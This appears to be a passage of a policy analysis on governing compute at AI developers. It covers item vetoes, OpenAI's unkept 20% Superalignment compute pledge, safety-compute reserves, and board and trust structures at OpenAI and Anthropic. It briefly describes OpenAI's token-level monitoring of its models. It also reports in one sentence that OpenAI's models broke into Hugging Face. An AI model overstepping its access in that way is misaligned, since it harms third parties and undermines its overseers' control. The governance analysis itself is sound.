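A package veto can still remove a single item if its holder can wait for a revised package. In Brown's example, President Gerald Ford vetoed a $3.3 billion military bill because it required advance notice to Congress of proposed base closings. Congress soon passed nearly the same bill with that clause changed, and Ford signed it.

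A company should let its board veto individual changes from last quarter's budget. It can't simply copy the American item veto, which is mainly a power to remove spending. In the example, where safety's share is cut from 5% to 4%, striking the whole safety line would leave safety with nothing, but striking the cut would restore the 5%. Another project would then have to give up 1,000 chips. The plan should name that project in advance, or the executive may take the chips from whatever the board values most after safety.

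### Evidence from American states

In 1985, 43 of the 50 state governors had some form of item veto. Holtz-Eakin (1988), in *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets*, studied the budgets of 48 states from 1966 to 1983. He first compared each state's average over the whole period and found no consistent effect of the veto. In the simpler of his two comparisons, the only significant difference was that states with an item veto spent more on capital projects, such as roads and buildings.

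He did find effects when he followed each state from year to year. They were clearest when the opposing party controlled both houses of the legislature but the governor's party had enough seats in at least one to block an override. These conditions held in only 14% of his observations. His estimates imply the following changes in a state's annual spending per resident, in 1972 dollars.

| | Democratic governor | Republican governor |
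|---|---|---|
| Current spending | −22.11 | −0.60 |
| Capital projects | +0.75 | −10.68 |
| Grants to local governments | +13.16 | +5.13 |
| Total | −8.20 | −6.15 |

Some of the estimates are not statistically significant, so the exact amounts deserve little weight. Still, under Democratic governors the division of the money changed much more than the total, so an evaluator who looked only at the total would have missed most of the effect. The same mistake would be worse at an AI developer, where the conflict is mainly over how to divide the compute.

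Carter and Schap (1990), in *Line-Item Veto*, were more sceptical. They reported that most studies comparing states had found no significant effects from the item veto, and they found none in their own tests. They also concluded from a formal model that an item veto changes the outcome only in certain settings. Brown accepted that the effect depends on the circumstances, but his simulations suggested that those circumstances may be common.

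Later studies disagree about how much the item veto helps governors shape budgets. De Magalhães and Ferrero (2009) used data from 38 states between 1960 and 2006 to compare legislatures in which the governor's party had narrowly won a majority with those in which it had narrowly missed one. In states with an item veto, taxes were 13% higher when the governor's party had the majority. They found no significant difference in the nine states where the governor could veto only whole bills. This suggests that the item veto helps governors hold down taxes when the other party runs the legislature. But *Politics, partisanship and the power to veto* (2018) concluded that the power does very little, if anything, to help governors shape state budgets.

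Brown offered two reasons why an effect might be hard to find. Legislators who expect the governor to strike an item may leave it out, so the veto works without anyone using it. In addition, 41 states constitutionally limit each bill to one subject, which also makes it harder to hide an unpopular item in a popular package. An AI developer probably has no such rule, so an item veto might make more difference there than in a typical state.

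Cause and effect are also hard to separate because states choose their own rules. Thrifty voters might want both an item veto and a small budget. In *Endogenous Budget Institutions And Political Insulation*, De Figueiredo (2001) studied why states adopt the item veto. Holtz-Eakin's year-by-year method removes lasting differences between states, but 28 states had adopted the veto between 1860 and 1900, long before his data begin. So he mostly observed changes in which party held power, and saw very few states gain the veto.

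### The Line Item Veto Act

The federal government tried something similar under the Line Item Veto Act, which took effect in January 1997. After signing a bill into law, the president had five days to cancel individual amounts of spending or limited tax benefits in it. Congress could restore an item only by passing another bill, which the president could also veto, so it would usually need two-thirds of each house.

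*The Line Item Veto Act After One Year* (Davis and Rafferty, 1998), written for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that President Bill Clinton cancelled 82 items in 11 laws. The cancellations would have saved about $355 million in the 1998 fiscal year, or 0.02% of federal spending of nearly $1.7 trillion, and just under $1 billion over five years. Congress and the courts then reversed some of them, which reduced the five-year saving to less than $600 million.

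The effect on particular programmes was larger. Clinton struck 38 projects worth $287 million from the military construction spending law, or 3.1% of the money in it. He cancelled no more than 0.09% of the money in any other spending law. One of his reasons was that design work on the projects had not started, so the military was unlikely to use the money that year. Members of Congress replied that his information was out of date, and Clinton admitted that this was true of some projects. McMurtry reported in *Item Veto* that Congress restored all 38 projects in February 1998, by 78 votes to 20 in the Senate and 347 to 69 in the House.

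A court reversed another of Clinton's cancellations, which concerned federal employees' right to switch pension plans. He had classified a fall in employees' pension contributions as spending he could cancel, and the court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Clinton estimated that the cancellation would save $854 million over five years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $100 million. A company could have a similar dispute over authority if its rules did not specify exactly which items the board may strike.

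Clinton's most common reason for cancelling an item was that he had not asked for it in his own budget. In congressional testimony that McMurtry cites, Robert Reischauer, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that governors had mainly used the item veto to replace the legislature's priorities with their own. The power could even increase spending, because a president could offer to spare a legislator's project in return for a vote for one of the president's own. An officer with favourite projects at an AI developer could make the same kind of bargain.

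A veto holder's objections are a poor guide to what they will veto. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that an item veto could have saved $70 billion over six years. It assumed that the president would have struck everything his administration had objected to. The Congressional Research Service rejected that assumption and put the saving at $2 billion to $3 billion, probably less. The head of the office later conceded that the actual saving might have been close to zero.

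Under the Act's "lockbox" rule, each cancellation that survived also lowered the legal limit on spending, so Congress couldn't spend the same money on something else. Davis and Rafferty suggested that this may have made the president reluctant to cancel large sums. Brookings' *Line Item Veto* predicted that the lockbox would fail, because politicians could waive the limits or call new spending an emergency. A company can't as easily keep refused chips out of use, because idle chips are expensive. If the board refuses a flagship project 5,000 chips, the company needs to record where they go instead, or the project may get them anyway, a few hundred at a time.

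The Supreme Court struck down the Line Item Veto Act on June 25, 1998, in *Clinton v. City of New York*. According to the Congressional Research Service (2000), the Court held that the Act violated the Constitution's presentment clause, which requires Congress to present a bill to the president to sign or return. The magazine Chronicles reports that the vote was six to three and that the majority reasoned the president was creating "a different law" from the one Congress had passed. Because the decision rested on the Constitution, it is not evidence about whether an item veto would work at a company.

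### Strong finance ministers

A company officer with a veto is more like a finance minister who can refuse other ministers' spending requests than a governor or president, who vetoes the bills of a separate legislature. In the 1990s Jürgen von Hagen, an economist, and Ian Harden, a legal scholar, explained why a government might want such a finance minister. Each spending minister gets the full credit for a new programme, while taxpayers as a whole bear the cost. Ministers who bargain as equals therefore tend to approve one another's requests and spend too much.

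Project leads at an AI developer have a similar motive. If one of ten leads asks for 1,000 more chips and the company takes them equally from all ten projects, the lead gives up 100 chips to get 1,000. An officer without a project of their own doesn't have this motive, and can refuse a request when the chips are worth more to the company where they already are.

Von Hagen and Harden compared European governments by how far their budget rules put the common interest ahead of the interests of individual ministries. Such comparisons score, for example, how much power the finance minister has in negotiations and how freely parliament can add spending. Countries with more centralised procedures tended to have smaller deficits and less debt. In later work, von Hagen, Mark Hallerberg and Rolf Strauch argued that a strong finance minister suits one-party governments and coalitions of like-minded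 parties. They argued that coalitions of rivals do better with spending targets negotiated in advance, since no party wants to give another party's minister that much power.

As with the item veto, it is hard to tell cause from effect. A government that already wants to cut its deficit may appoint a strong finance minister and back that minister's refusals, but it might have cut the deficit anyway. The research also deals mainly with total borrowing and spending. A finance minister can keep the total down while letting the prime minister's favourite programme grow at the expense of the rest. Similarly, an officer who limits only a developer's total compute could let the chief executive's project take compute from other projects.

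## Reserving compute for safety work

A board can reserve part of the company's compute for safety research before anyone writes the quarterly plan, leaving executives to divide the rest. This lets the board give safety research more compute than any executive proposes, which a veto can't do. The reserve also sets the reversion point for safety research, which is the compute it keeps if the board and executives can't agree on a plan.

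OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve compute for safety work in 2023. People familiar with the work say the company never kept it, though the wording was too vague for them to tell exactly how much compute they had been promised.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

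Journalists immediately read the promise in different ways. The South China Morning Post attached the four years to the compute OpenAI had secured, while The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* referred to 20% of "today's secured computing power". "Secured" might also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. OpenAI promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment rather than to a specific team, and it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted chips that the Superalignment team never used.

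*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on about six anonymous sources, reports that the team itself didn't know what the promise meant. One source listed three possible readings. The table applies them to the invented company, which has 100,000 chips, and uses 1% as the low figure in the third reading. A chip-year is the use of one chip for a year.

| Reading | Years 1 to 3, chips each year | Year 4, chips | Total chip-years |
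|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% each year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% each year, then the rest | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

The hypothetical company already gives safety research 5,000 chips, so under the second reading it could pledge 20% without reallocating any. Under the third, nobody could show that it had broken the pledge until the fourth year.

Kahn's sources said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one,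 but one source said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman and the staff revolted. Another source said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. A reserve should make such influence unnecessary, but the announcement gave nobody outside management the power to enforce the pledge.

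Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company didn't answer Fortune's request for comment. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work for future ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes don't mention the 20%.

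In a later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

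Some of the New Yorker's sources may also have spoken to Fortune, so the two accounts may not be independent, but both agree with what Leike said under his own name. On the weakest reading of its promise, OpenAI might have come close to keeping it. That reading requires 5% a year of the chips OpenAI had at the time of the announcement. If its stock had doubled since then, 2% of the new stock would equal 4% of the old one. But if Murati did say that the commitment was unrealistic, she can't have had such an easy target in mind.

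### Safety compute and the cost of monitoring in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research. It gave no percentage, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish one either.

The same statement shows that reserving chips for safety work may not be enough. OpenAI had tightened the security of its research systems that summer, and many jobs involving Astra had to stop until engineers moved them to safer environments. The company said it was moving safety and alignment work first. Without that priority, a safety team could have been barred from running experiments on the chips reserved for it.

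The 20% overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring applies only to the inference compute being monitored. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The overhead varies widely between jobs. OpenAI won't charge customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

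This 20% is different from the 2023 figure. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that OpenAI was not claiming to devote a fifth of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. In August, the monitoring covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for OpenAI's stronger models, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI didn't say how much of its compute those jobs used. By November, it was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, so the total compute used for monitoring has probably grown even if the rate has not.

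If the hypothetical company monitors inference that uses 25,000 chips, the monitoring takes another 5,000 chips. The company could count those 5,000 as safety work and fill a 5% reserve without doing any safety research.

### A percentage of what, and over which period

The phrase "secured to date" matters because developers' stocks of chips grow fast. Suppose a company reserves 20% of its chips for safety and doubles its stock at the start of each later year. The reserve could be 20% of today's chips or 20% of the stock at any given time.

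| Year | Company's chips | Reserve of 20,000 chips, as a share | Reserve of 20% of current stock, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 10% | 40,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 5% | 80,000 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 2.5% | 160,000 |

Over the four years, the fixed reserve gives safety work 80,000 chip-years, or 5.3% of the company's compute. The growing reserve gives it 300,000 chip-years. Doubling every year is a realistic assumption, since the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI.

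The board also has to choose whether to set the reserve as a share of all compute or of research compute. In the invented company, 20% of all compute is 20,000 chips and 20% of research compute is 10,000. Research compute excludes chips in partners' data centres that the company can't move to research. But using it as the base lets executives shrink the reserve, for example by recording compute used to produce training data as compute used to serve customers.

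The reserve also needs a set period over which it is measured. If the company only has to average 5% over a year, executives can withhold the chips until December, when the model that the safety team wanted to study may already be on sale. A strict daily minimum would leave chips idle whenever an experiment wasn't ready. The company could instead require an average of 5,000 chips over each quarter and at least 2,500 in any week.

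A developer can have legitimate reasons for giving safety work more compute in later years. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher first and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work, so the team might well have needed more chips in the fourth year than in the first. A board that accepts such a plan should write the yearly amounts into it at the start.

### Chip quality and borrowing

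If the hypothetical company replaces the 5,000 chips reserved for safety work with older ones that are half as fast, the reserve still contains 5,000 chips but provides half the computing power. Measuring the reserve in operations instead of chips would account for the difference in speed, but some experiments also need thousands of chips with fast connections between them, or enough memory to hold the newest model. A larger number of old chips may not meet those needs.

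A company has good reason not to run everything on its best hardware. OpenAI uses premium systems "where capability matters most" and looks for efficiency elsewhere, according to *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*. The reserve's terms should prevent executives from deciding alone that safety work doesn't need premium systems. A company could give safety the same mix of chips as its flagship project and let the head of safety trade new chips for a larger number of old ones, since small experiments often run well on old hardware.

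Other projects should be able to borrow idle chips reserved for safety work, because unused chip time can't be saved for later. The head of safety would have to approve each loan and be able to recall the chips at short notice, say within a day, so borrowers could run only jobs that they can interrupt.

Longer loans need a rule for returning the compute. If the flagship project borrows 4,000 chips from the safety reserve for six weeks, it uses about 4 million chip-hours. It could replace them by lending 4,000 chips of the same quality to safety work for the next six weeks. If the company delays the return until after the launch, safety work will have less compute before the launch, which the reserve was supposed to prevent.

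Safety teams should still be able to compete for chips outside the reserve. Otherwise, executives could treat the 5% reserve as a ceiling and refuse any further request because safety teams already have their own chips.

### What counts as safety work, and who certifies it

OpenAI's announcement usefully described the Superalignment team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. It also called reinforcement learning from human feedback a current technique for aligning AI. This technique uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train the model further, which makes it both safer and more useful to customers. With a broad definition of alignment, executives could therefore count much of the flagship project's training towards the reserve.

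A narrower test, based on who controls the work, could limit the reserve to jobs that the head of safety can start, change and stop. A head of safety might still agree to run product work in return for a favour, but an evaluator can check who controls an experiment more easily than what it is for. Monitoring would fall outside the reserve, and each project would use its own compute for it. The flagship project would then have to include the extra 20% in its request for chips, which would give its sponsor a reason to look for ways to monitor with less compute.

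The person who certifies the reserve should have no project that gains from the result. That rules out the heads of research, who would like to count as much work as possible as safety work, and the head of safety, who could get more chips if less work counted. An internal auditor who reports to the board or an outside evaluator could certify the reserve, using records of actual use and a random sample of jobs.

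### When reserved compute replaces old compute

Even with careful definitions, a reserve may add less compute than its stated size. Suppose the board reserves 5,000 new chips for safety research, and the executives take back 3,000 of the 5,000 chips that safety research already had. The reserve still holds all 5,000 new chips, but safety research has gained only 2,000 overall.

American states can do the same with lottery profits set aside for schools. A legislature spends the lottery money on schools as promised, but moves some of the tax money it would have spent there to something else. *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (Evans and Zhang, 2007) tracked school spending and lottery revenue across states over time. It estimated that each dollar set aside for schools raised spending on them by roughly 50 to 70 cents, so the other 30 to 50 cents replaced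 existing funding.

At that rate, a reserve of 5,000 new chips would add 2,500 to 3,500 chips to safety work. The loss could be larger at an AI developer because compute budgets, unlike school budgets, usually aren't public.

Some laws forbid this kind of replacement. Title I, the main federal programme for American schools with many poor children, requires districts to use its money to supplement state and local funding, not replace it. Since a 2015 reform, districts have had to show that their method for dividing state and local money gives each school what it would have received without the federal grant. Another rule generally requires districts to maintain at least 90% of their earlier spending.

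Such rules are hard to enforce, because nobody can observe what a district would have spent without the grant. Gordon (2004), in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?*, studied changes in Title I grants that came from new census counts of poor children. State and local funding didn't respond at first, but within three years local governments had offset much of the change by cutting their own contributions. Her data predate the 2015 reform, so they don't show how well the newer rule works.

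Before the reserve begins, an AI developer could record how many chips each team uses for safety and require the board's consent to reduce that number. Gordon's result suggests that a check after the first quarter would be too early to find most of the replacement.

### The EU's provision on resources

In its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Union already asks some developers' boards to consider compute for safety work. Developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company's management body oversees whether the people responsible for managing severe risks from the company's models have appropriate resources, including compute, staff, money and information.

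The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show how they do so. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act but not for breaking the Code. The Act sets no minimum amount of compute for safety.

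Signing doesn't commit a company to much compute either. A board can "oversee" an allocation without having to approve it, and the company makes the first judgement of what is appropriate. The provision applies to people assigned responsibility for managing risk, so it may leave out long-term research like the Superalignment team's. Still, a director of a company that signed can cite the provision when asking how many chips the risk staff have, and an executive would find it awkward to refuse to answer.

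### The case against a fixed share

Critics of a fixed share can argue that it wastes chips. If the invented company had reserved 20,000 chips for a team of 25, each researcher would have had 800. Some experiments need that many, but a team that size might not have enough good experiments to keep the chips busy all year. Lending idle chips to other teams reduces the waste, but many large jobs can't use chips that the safety team may recall the next day. A board could start with a smaller reserve and increase it as the team grows.

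A large reserve also gives executives more reason to relabel other work as safety. Safety research in the invented company uses 5,000 chips, so a sudden requirement of 20%, or 20,000 chips, would leave a gap of 15,000. Executives could fill it most quickly by relabelling existing work that sounds like safety. With a reserve of 7%, the gap would be 2,000 chips, and a certifier could examine the newly labelled jobs one by one.

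The hardest objection to answer is that some safety work is inseparable from building the product. OpenAI argues that responsible development requires alignment and safety work that is "tightly integrated". In 2026 it described training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. This training happens in the same runs that make the models better at their tasks. Any rule that counted, say, 30% of such a run's compute as safety work would be arbitrary.

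But a product team often wants to do this work anyway, because customers want a model that reports honestly what it has done. Reserved compute matters more for research that no launch depends on. For example, the Superalignment team planned to train misaligned models deliberately to test whether its methods could detect the worst problems. Outside researchers often can't do such work on the most advanced models because they lack the access and the chips.

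## Choosing who holds the power and who can remove them

A veto or a reserved share of compute protects safety research only if whoever enforces it can refuse the chief executive and keep their position. A company can give this power to its full board, a board committee, or an outside trust. The choice depends on who appoints the members, who can remove them, what they stand to gain, and who can rewrite the rules.

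If the hypothetical company has nine directors, three of them executives, the full board is a weak check. The executives need only two of the six outside directors to form a five-vote majority for moving 4,000 of the safety team's chips to the flagship project. A committee of three outside directors could refuse the transfer with two votes. But a board can usually choose its committees' members and take back their powers, so the same five directors could replace the committee, though this would take time and be hard to do quietly.

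An outside trust is harder for the board to dissolve, and its trustees are less likely to own shares or owe their seats to the chief executive. But trustees may meet rarely and know little about the company's daily work, so they can't sensibly rule on urgent requests for chips. They are better placed to choose and remove the directors who make such decisions.

### The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

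In November 2023, OpenAI's full board used the strongest power a board has when it fired Altman, saying that he had lost its confidence. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Investors had no vote on the decision.

Altman was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a pressure campaign by OpenAI's staff, venture capital firms and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion, and many employees held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Sutskever changed sides, and two of the other three directors who had fired Altman resigned.

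The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. If the employees had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost nobody in it. The board had also told the staff very little about its reasons, which made them harder to win over.

Employees have less reason to revolt when a board refuses a training run or a transfer of chips than when it fires the chief executive. But if the chief executive ignores the refusal, the board's last resort is dismissal, which failed in 2023. A board that wants its refusals obeyed therefore needs some support among the staff before a dispute begins.

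After losing the dispute over Altman's removal, OpenAI's nonprofit board also nearly lost its formal powers. Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

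OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month Leike resigned. Directors Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman led it (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior technical employees joined them, so six of the first nine members, including Altman, worked for the company. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

Four months later the board made the committee independent of management. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed four members, none of them employees. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could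 delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The wording left unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's restructuring gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a chance to settle who would control the company. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and about 26% of its value.

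OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit. It requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

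It is less clear whether the approval right covers compute. A director at the invented company could argue that taking 4,000 chips from safety research is an action relating to safety. The chief executive could reply that the committee oversees processes for "model development and deployment", and that a budget is neither. The contract might settle the point, but OpenAI has not published the relevant wording.

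The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. The chair may attend all the board's meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.

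When OpenAI made these commitments, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. A director on both boards may have to reject, as a committee member, a launch plan they had supported as a company director. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The nonprofit also has its own financial interest. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026. The directors can't keep this money, but a delay that cut the company's value by 10% would leave the nonprofit with about $20 billion less for its charitable work.

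The memorandum restricts changes to these rules, mostly by requiring notice. The nonprofit must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. It must give 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change that would remove its sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorney general can then object, but cannot block the change without further action. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. The nonprofit's board can still decide to give up the special shares that its control depends on.

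In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the company's original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

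### Evidence that the committee has delayed releases

Days after the agreements, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He told O'Brien that its proceedings were confidential (*The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025).

Kolter later answered in court, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions the committee asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

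His testimony is a better answer to Weissman than anything in the agreements, because it concerns actual use of the power. But the quoted testimony doesn't specify which models were delayed, why, or for how long. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. To tell which, an evaluator would need to know whether either request moved a planned launch date.

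The committee may also lack the staff to use its power well. Its members are part-time, and the coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the coalition could not find out whether the committee had heard about earlier warning signs. OpenAI said only that the committee would oversee the investigation.

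The California memorandum offers a way to fix this because it requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the employees and other resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore ask that board for its own analysts, and the company would have little ground to refuse.

In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He presumably fills the second seat reserved for a director who serves only the nonprofit, but California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which read strictly means someone already on the board in October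 2025.

If the other members are still the ones from 2024, Christiano and Kolter would need a third vote to refuse anything, and that vote would have to come from someone who also sits on the company's board.

### Anthropic's trust

In 2023, Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over its board. According to Anthropic, the trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five, including Christiano. The trust holds a special share, Class T, which carries no claim on profits but now lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

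Anthropic kept this arrangement in its prospectus, but the trust still has no general veto over training runs, releases or compute. It also can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out, and can act only through the directors it elects. Trustees who objected to a six-week transfer of chips would have to persuade or replace those directors, and the transfer might be over before they succeeded.

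Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients in 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. She seems to have the better argument, because directors the trust elects could still vote to fire the chief executive, and staff and investors could still revolt.

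The trustees are mostly known for work outside AI. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January, according to Anthropic (2026). CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported the arrival of the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. According to the blog thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The lack of a safety focus matters less for choosing directors than it would for judging a training run.

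### The founders' votes and changes to the trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders also have voting power through their company, Founder LLC, which owns one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share. While all seven remain, any four can decide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the votes of three other founders to get a majority. One of the other six is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

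According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through another special share, Class E, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who give away their shares may care more about the company's mission than about its valuation. Still, OpenAI's chief executive defeated its board in 2023 with the support of the staff, and at Anthropic a similar alliance would have a formal vote.

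The trust's original design also included a "failsafe". Most changes to the trust would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without them. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped to design the trust, explains that the required supermajority grows as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful. An evaluator should ask what the current percentage is and whose votes count towards it.

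Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Once most founders have left and their special share is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Shareholders would then usually need two annual meetings to replace a majority of directors through ordinary elections. This protects directors whether they refuse a popular project or never refuse anything.

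### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive. The report does not describe what the committee can refuse, so a director or evaluator would have to check its charter to see whether it can stop a model release or a transfer of compute.

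The charter of a two-member committee also has to provide for a tie. If a release needs the committee's approval, either member can block it by voting no, but if the committee has only a veto, both members must agree to block the release.

Because the trust elects most directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. That status lets it put executives on the committee that nominates directors, and it is doing so with Daniela Amodei. The trust still decides who fills its own seats, but an executive whose projects need chips will help choose candidates for the board.

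| | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members | Nonprofit's board | Existing trustees |
| How members leave | Nonprofit's board can replace them | Terms end after one year |
| Financial interest | Nonprofit owns a large stake; some members also sit on the company's board | Trustees have no financial interest |
| Who can change its powers | Nonprofit's board, with notice to California | Trustees with the board or stockholders; a large stockholder supermajority without them |
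| Power over a release | Can halt it | Only through the directors it elects |

OpenAI's committee has the stronger power over a release, while Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company's profits. A developer could combine these advantages by having an outside trust appoint the committee that holds the veto and by barring the board from removing committee members without the trust's consent.

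### Google, Meta and xAI

Directors at the other large developers depend more directly on founders' votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Musk's concentrated power with how Anthropic divides control among seven people.

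Zuckerberg and Musk are also the chief executives of their companies, so a director who refused one of their favourite projects could lose their seat at the next election. At Alphabet the founders, rather than the chief executive, have the power to remove directors.

Meta also shows how little other shareholders can do. Activist shareholders raised children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the same issue.

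### Public financial control boards

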